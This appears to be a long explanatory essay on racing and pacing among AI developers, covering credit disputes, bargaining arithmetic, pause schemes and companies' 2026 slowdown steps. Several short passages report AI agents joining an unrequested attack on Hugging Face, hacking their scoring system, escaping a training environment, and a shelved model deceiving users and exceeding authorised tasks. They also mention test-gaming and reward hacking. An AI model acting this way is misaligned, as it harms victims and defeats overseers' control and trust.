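| 22 August | A proof-checking program confirms the first of their AI-generated proofs, and they begin turning such proofs into readable papers |
| 1 September | OpenAI starts work after hearing rumours that someone has solved two of the prize problems |
| 3 September | Buckmaster hears that news of their progress has reached OpenAI and contacts a mathematician there |
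| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach their result, after 88 hours |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces it |

Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked at Anthropic. Bubeck gives a different account of their conversations. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI denies any connection between its proof and other research. If Buckmaster is right, a mathematician nearly lost credit for a collaboration across companies because those companies were rivals.

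OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the problem but doesn't intend to claim the $1 million. It probably cared more about the prestige of solving the problem and what that might bring in later.

A computer can check the formal version of the proof, so an error made in haste is unlikely to go unnoticed. Nobody has a comparable way to check that a company has tested a model's safety properly, so haste there is more dangerous. But haste can do other harm in mathematics. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed before verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding. Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to make their proofs understandable when OpenAI started work.

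### Rankings and secrecy

Companies can repeatedly win and lose first place in benchmark rankings, whereas a famous problem can be solved for the first time only once. OpenAI and Anthropic are level on Epoch's index, so even a small improvement could give either of them the lead.

A company can also improve its score by changing the conditions of the test. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on ways to do this at the olympiad without finding better students. For example, a team leader could have all six students attempt every problem and submit only the best answer, or quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. If each student has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the six will solve it. Companies that don't disclose their methods in advance therefore can't fairly claim that one score is better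 than another.

Secrecy can last longer at AI companies than in science. Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists and found that 80% rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published them. But these scientists had to release their data when they published, so others eventually benefited. An AI company can announce a score, get the credit and keep its method secret. OpenAI said that its olympiad model used new general-purpose techniques, but did not explain them in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the result.

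Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers may reduce the company's prestige, because its researchers could lose credit for a discovery if someone else publishes it during the embargo.

### What the founders wrote

Emails that became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders cared from the beginning about being first. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk argued for higher pay because without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world.

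Both men gave reasons other than glory. But someone who wants to keep a dangerous rival from winning will behave much like someone who wants the honour of winning, and a person with both motives may not know which is stronger. Close colleagues can't always tell either. In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Altman, for himself and Greg Brockman, that they didn't understand "why the CEO title is so important to you", and asked whether AGI was really Altman's main motivation. They suspected another motive, but the email doesn't establish that he had one.

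### How prestige brings in people and money

A reputation for being ahead helps a company hire, which helps it stay ahead. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* (2025), many AI researchers competed in mathematics when they were young, so an olympiad result means more to them than most benchmarks do. Investors seem to pay for reputation too. Safe Superintelligence has a high valuation despite having no product, presumably because of Sutskever's earlier work.

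Reputation also affects how people divide the credit for a discovery. Hill and Stein found that when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, the winner got 65% of the two papers' citations, but when an obscure laboratory beat a well-known one, the winner got only 46%, less than the loser. If people treat AI companies similarly, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could come second now and then and still get credit, while a new company would have to come first to get noticed. The established leaders could then slow down with the least harm to their reputations.

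### Ways of sharing the credit

Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure to hurry. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, which was often the hardest step, other scientists usually let that team work out the structure without competition. Hill and Stein report that the custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Frontier developers are probably few enough to maintain such a custom, but they show little sign of wanting one. For example, when OpenAI heard that someone might have solved two of the prize problems, it started work on several of them.

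Some scientific journals have promised to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has recently published the same result. This makes the rewards for first and second place more equal, which should reduce the temptation to race. Hill and Stein think such policies could help but don't show that any has made scientists more careful.

Large collaborations have had more success with shared credit. In 2007, the American gravitational-wave project LIGO and its European counterpart Virgo agreed to pool their data and publish together. LIGO detected the first gravitational wave in September 2015, while Virgo's detector was off for an upgrade. Virgo's scientists still signed the paper, and the two groups spent five months checking the result before announcing it. They could take their time because no other project was likely to beat them. But the Nobel Prize for the discovery went to three people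 from LIGO, so rivals who agree to share credit can't control how outsiders give it.

The race to sequence the human genome was more like the AI race, because it set a company, Celera, against a publicly funded project. After a long and hostile contest, the leaders of the two efforts announced their results together at the White House in June 2000. The joint announcement spared both sides the embarrassment of coming second, but it came too late to slow the race. Both sides had only incomplete drafts at the time, and they published separately the following year.

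AI companies can already earn some credit for safety, as Anthropic did with its proposal for embedded evaluators. Credit for withholding a model is harder to earn, because outsiders can't see it. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI became famous when it released ChatGPT that November.

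An outside evaluator could make restraint more visible by recording when a company reached a result and keeping the record confidential until the company was ready to publish. The French Academy of Sciences has long stored sealed, dated letters in a similar way, in which scientists describe unpublished discoveries. A company with such a record could delay an announcement or a release without losing its claim to have been first, but it would still have a reason to hurry the research.

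## Agreeing on limits before the most powerful systems exist

Rivals can agree on how to divide a prize more easily before they know which of them will win it. A company that might come first or second has reason to accept a limit that is fair to both the leader and the runner-up. Once it is clearly ahead, it gives up more by accepting the same limit.

### The bargain before and after one company pulls ahead

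Two companies are trying to build a system worth 100 points to whoever builds it. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If they race, the chance of disaster is 20%. If they agree on a limit and keep to it, the chance is 5% and they share the prize.

While they are level, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40, to each of them. An equal split under the agreement is worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 100, or 47.5, so both should sign. Then A makes a discovery and becomes 90% likely to win.

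| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing while level | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Racing when A is 90% likely to win | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Agreement, equal shares | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Agreement, 85% to A and 15% to B | 80.75 | 14.25 | 95 |

A now refuses equal shares because it expects 72 points from racing. But the agreement still adds 15 points to the total, whoever is ahead, so both companies would gain from an 85/15 split, or from any other split that gives A between about 76% and 92%.

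A lead therefore doesn't by itself rule out a late agreement. The difficulties are dividing the gains, checking what the other company does and believing its promises.

Companies can easily fail to agree on a division when they are too confident. If A and B are evenly matched but each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 48 from racing, for a total of 96, while the agreement has only 95 to share. Checking compliance is hard because companies can hide their best systems, which can undermine pacing in the formal models. An 85/15 split also requires B to trust A to hand over 15% of the prize after A has won and no longer needs B's cooperation. If B gets nothing when A breaks its promise, B should sign only if it thinks A is at least 56% likely to keep it.

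An early agreement helps companies most in deciding how to divide shares, because they know less about who will win and so have less to argue over. It doesn't make their promises easier to believe. If A and B agree on equal shares and A then pulls ahead, A can still gain 24.5 points by breaking the agreement and racing.

They could remove that temptation by agreeing at the start that whichever company pulls ahead gets 85%. While they are level, each still expects 47.5, the average of the leader's 80.75 and the other company's 14.25. But each would then have a reason to race for the lead before the shares became final.

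Developers may have less time to agree on limits than their public models suggest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models are equally capable, but their unreleased ones may not be. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model from November scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

### The case against early limits

A limit that developers choose early may restrict the wrong thing. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, a level that no known model had then reached. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this in a single run, often much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 never to exceed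 that figure, it could have built most of its 2026 models without breaking the promise.

Companies can also drop early promises. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, and OpenAI left the assist clause out of its new principles. These promises were easy to keep when the companies made them, so they were poor evidence of what the companies would do later.

Another objection is that limits on American companies can last only as long as their lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Dario Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *We Must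 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he instead asks for legislation that includes speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development.

The objection that a limit might target the wrong danger is the easiest to answer, because an agreement can include a procedure for changing the limit. But if any company can demand a revision whenever the limit starts to bind, the limit won't restrain anyone.

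### Conditional promises

A company can promise to slow its development of new models if its rivals do the same. This is less risky than slowing down alone, because if one company breaks its promise, the others are free to speed up again. Each company, or an evaluator it trusts, has to observe how fast the others are developing their models.

Two companies that each promise to slow down if the other does can both keep their promises while racing forever, each waiting for the other to go first. Treaties handle this by setting a condition for taking effect. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, after at least 11 parties responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of the restricted chemicals had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set a much harder condition, ratification by 44 named states, and has never taken effect.

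Developers would also have to choose how many companies must make a promise before it takes effect. If all five leading American companies must make it, any one of them can block it. If only three must, the other two can keep racing and recruit researchers from the companies that slowed down.

Conditional promises are also fragile, because a false report of cheating can end them. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each quarter, an agreement that collapses at the first alarm has only an 85% chance of lasting two years. It would be more likely to last if companies responded to a small breach by speeding up only slightly and allowed time to investigate.

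A developer's promise to limit its work can depend on how dangerous the work is instead of on what rivals do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new uses for existing models. This avoids slowing anyone down before there is a reason to, but someone still has to decide when a company has crossed a threshold.

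### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme that combines the two kinds of condition. A dangerous result at one company would stop similar work at all of them.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as developing new biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
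3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the test it failed.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce a pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who watches for breaches | What happens after a breach | Who ends the pause |
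|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

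Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. They think the single auditor offers the best mix of effectiveness and realism for now, and that the law should eventually require pauses. In 2023, they thought only METR could be that auditor, but METR still has no power to order a pause.

The scheme gives companies a reason to share safety work, since a failure at one interrupts business at the rest. It also gives them reasons to cheat. A leading company could report a false danger to keep its rivals from catching up, and a trailing one could do so to gain time. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions secret and protecting whistleblowers, which would make cheating harder but wouldn't remove the motive.

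A pause on large training runs could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when the runs resume, if engineers spend the pause improving their methods on small models. To prevent this, a pause has to cover research into more capable models as well as the training runs, and research is harder to observe.

Penalties for breaking an agreement would have to be very large. In the earlier bargain, A could gain 24.5 points by breaking an equal-shares agreement. If it had a 50% chance of getting caught, only a penalty above 49 points would deter it, which is more than the 47.5 it could expect from keeping the agreement. Courts rarely impose penalties on that scale, so better detection is probably more useful than bigger fines.

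Alaga and Schuett don't specify what result should count as failing, which they admit is one of the hardest parts of the scheme. A government could postpone the question by stopping all developers at once, though someone would still need a test for ending the pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a compulsory temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. It argues that the US government could order this today with little preparation.

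### Sharing the gains in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to share the gains from AI. A company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy.

For example, a company might promise half of any annual profit above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion). If it made $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $900 billion. No company today makes close to $1.2 trillion, so signing would cost nothing for now, which is a good reason to ask companies early.

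A clause like this makes it less alarming for the public if one company wins, but it may not slow the race much. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win under their 5% agreement. By cutting safety, A can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but this would also raise the chance of disaster from 5% to 10%. If the winner keeps everything, A's expected payoff rises from 47.5 to 54, so it cuts safety. If the winner gives half to the public, both figures are halved, and A still cuts safety because its expected payoff is still higher.

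Paying the loser works better. If the winner gets 60 points and the loser 40, A expects 47.5 points from being careful and 46.8 from cutting safety, so it stays careful. But a payment between rivals would raise more questions under competition law than a donation to the public would.

Auditors would have to check profits, which are much easier to observe than dangerous capabilities, and a court could order a company to pay what it owed. However, a company might keep its reported profits low by using its best AI internally or moving income to a subsidiary. Courts might also find it hard to make a company pay if it controlled a decisive technology.

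OpenAI's history shows that a company can abandon such a promise before any money is due. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause would be more durable if outsiders could legally enforce it and the company couldn't change it alone.

### Competing measures of progress

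Conditional promises and coordinated pauses both need a trigger that rivals can observe. No measure can show exactly where the danger begins, and uncertainty about that ruined cooperation in the threshold experiments. But a shared measure could show whether a company had crossed an agreed line.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Anthropic published methods for measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power between different kinds of work. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify.

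OpenAI made a different proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors see where it stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

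If a model assigns probability q to the correct next fragment of text, its loss on that fragment is −log q. The model's loss is the average of these values over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects today's methods of checking models to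 become less reliable in that range.

He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

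Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss misses everything a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

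| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the capability index. Loss can fail to track capability for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on loss set slightly below GPT-4's would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

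The second drawback Kaplan lists is that developers could change their score by adjusting their training or the format of the test. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also suspects that a company could easily make its model's perplexity look worse without losing any ability the company cared about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game. The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them that its developers never intended.

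Developers also measure loss on different scales. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per fragment. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, the one that splits it into 150 fragments scores 0.8 and the one that splits it into 200 scores 0.6. A minimum of 0.7 would stop only the second. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and measuring loss per character would remove most of the difference.

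The larger obstacle is that each company tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the scores improve but not the scores themselves. The Rupture Brief observes that OpenAI's proposal names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply brings in embedded evaluators. An evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text if the companies gave it access to the models right after pretraining.

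Anthropic would prefer to combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others, oaoage reports. A combination is harder to game but makes a trigger harder to define. If any one of three measures could start a slowdown, and each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 27% chance of slowing down unnecessarily. If all three were required, a real danger that showed up in only one would not trigger a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI still disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026).

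Limiting how companies use their computing power would avoid some of this dispute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use it and let an independent auditor check. Companies would then limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, so a company could slow its research and still earn money.

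As the formal models recommend, this kind of disclosure shows how hard a company is pushing now but reveals less than a loss curve about how close it is to a breakthrough. The weak point is that a company could label capability research as safety work. For the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the classification error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

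They calculate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven AI progress by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make such progress safe, and would use the time to put a more lasting agreement in place.

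## The 2026 calls to slow down, and what the companies did

In the second half of 2026, pacing went from an idea in research papers to one that the companies' leaders publicly supported. In September, leaders of the four largest American developers agreed that progress should slow, and by December two of those companies had held back some of their work.

### The break-in and the employees' statement

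About 700 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's August investigation. Nobody had asked them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was scoring them.

The same month, employees of rival developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

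The signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing down later. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they proposed no speed limit, date or measure of progress. The government could grant the whole request without delaying any training run, which probably made it easier for people with very different opinions to sign.

Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. None of the first 20 people on the list works for SpaceXAI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, has 1,134 signatories. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, perhaps because they worried about their employers' reaction. The total later rose to 1,171.

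Some signatories wanted more than the statement requested. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that only coordination could slow the race, because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Schulman signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This matters in an assurance game, where a company that would prefer to be careful still races if it doubts that its rivals will be careful too. After July, each company knew that senior people at several of its rivals wanted the option of slowing down. But they gave up little by signing, so their signatures were weak evidence of what their companies would do.

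### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a badly behaved group of agents might do if it were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

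Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first campaigned for one, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could make good use of the extra time.

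He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

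For the third step, Amodei listed agreements in order of difficulty, ABC News reported. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before each release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

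Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through."

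These endorsements came with very different commitments. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic on evaluators. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis made no comparable promise that day. Musk also had less to lose, since he had conceded in July that Anthropic was ahead, and a slowdown by the leaders would help SpaceXAI catch up.

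Altman elaborated on his position over the following days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have a downside but thought it was worthwhile because it would maintain confidence in American companies. He told ABC News readers, in effect, that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, but did not take pacing to mean that innovation should stop. Amodei had also distinguished pacing from stopping innovation in his essay.

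### How much time the lead over China allows

Amodei argued that if American companies slow down without China, they should not give up more than their lead, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Otherwise, he said, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, and Chinese developers keep going at full speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts 18 months. In that time they make the progress that would have taken nine months at full speed, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they drop only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 36 months, but they still gain only nine months, because slowing down can't gain them more time than the lead they started with.

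Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But by his own figures, American companies acting without China could gain a year at most, and usually less.

A modest slowdown in China would let American developers slow down for much longer before losing their lead. If Chinese developers dropped to 80% of their former speed while the Americans went at half speed, the lead would shrink by only 0.3 months each month. The lead would last 30 months, and the Americans would gain 15 months for safety work. An agreement or a shortage of chips could produce such a slowdown. Amodei supports both negotiation and export controls, though controls might make the Chinese government less willing to negotiate.

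The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast without new American models to learn from. If their progress depends partly on following the Americans, they would slow down too, and the limit would be less strict than it looks.

### What each company did

In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when an AI agent got out of the closed environment where it was training. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

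On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship. Shelving GPT-6.1 also made commercial sense, because businesses are unlikely to want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

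Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay and about a week before OpenAI released its new model. Both companies had said that pacing would not mean stopping, so neither release broke a promise. But customers could not have told from the release dates that the companies had agreed to slow down.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to copy it, and to improve its alignment. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and said no incident had caused it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work has not gone well enough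 by January.

Anthropic also said in the essay that it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, and that it is moving staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them. Together they may make up only about 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but they come from the teams that determine how fast its models improve.

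*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is different from a delay in pretraining. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it doesn't slow research if the company keeps using the model internally. A delay in pretraining postpones the next model for everyone, including Anthropic's own researchers.

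In February, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training alone, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). By November, Anthropic was delaying a training run by six weeks on its own. Such a delay is much easier to manage than an indefinite stop, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had changed its mind about stopping alone.

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have done less in public. DeepMind was already working on safety with OpenAI and Anthropic in September, but there seem to be no reports of a delay or a waiting period at either DeepMind or SpaceXAI. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei most wants to slow down, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

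| Step | Who had taken it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI on narrower terms |
| Pausing training and testing of the most capable models | OpenAI alone |
| Withholding a model that did badly in alignment tests | OpenAI alone |
| Putting off a stock market listing to work on safety | OpenAI alone |
| Delaying the next model's pretraining | Anthropic alone |
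| Waiting 14 days before a new model helps to improve its successors | Anthropic alone, as an experiment |
| Moving staff from building models to safety work | Anthropic alone |
| Shared capability limits that depend on safeguards | Nobody; OpenAI proposes them for all developers |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Nobody; Amodei wants a law |

A rival has clearly matched only one of the steps in the table, and that step doesn't slow any developer down. Rivals have had only a few days to respond to Anthropic's November steps, but more than two months to respond to OpenAI's September pause. None of the steps binds every developer.

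Neither company has bound itself for long. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day wait as experimental. Amodei calls Anthropic's actions "first steps" that it hopes "to formalize over time", so for now they are mostly trials that the company could end. Trials are easier to attempt than permanent commitments, but a rival can't base its plans on a restraint that may end within months.

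### How much difference the delays make

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead.

Lifland gets a far smaller number by estimating how much the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median is only two or three days in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, though Lifland suspects that this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while they wait, so the training run will start later but should produce a better model than it would have in November.

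The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies to each new frontier model. If every new model doubles the speed of research, researchers using the old model for those 14 days do only as much as they could have done in seven days with the new one. They would lose seven days per model, or 28 days over four generations.

In Lifland's modelling, keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's version covers only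 models that advance the frontier, which leaves the company some room to decide when it applies.

Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying alone. The difference roughly indicates how much competition holds Anthropic back. It also suggests that Anthropic sees the situation as an assurance game, in which it would do considerably more if it knew its rivals would too.

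Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that six weeks was too short to matter. There were also rumours that weekend, which Anthropic has not confirmed, that it had found a way to use AI to break encryption, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

If investors do reward delays, a company loses less by slowing down, which the race to the top depends on. But rivals can learn little about a company's intentions from a delay that raises its share price, because a reckless company would gladly announce one too. The staff transfers are probably a better signal, because they take experienced people away from building models. METR's team inside Anthropic could also check that the transfers happened, since it has already worked with staffing data.

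### Rules for everyone

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. They consider this a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes compared with people. They set out two principles. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the first as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

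The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it suggests perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They say every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

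Downes, a Canadian education researcher, thinks this is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principles, because a limit that loosens only when safeguards improve could still stop a careless company, but it fits the proposal as it stands. As Constantin points out, OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until someone outside a company decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, the company can loosen its own limit whenever it wants.

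Amodei's legislative proposals are more specific about who decides. Companies would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The government could also block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

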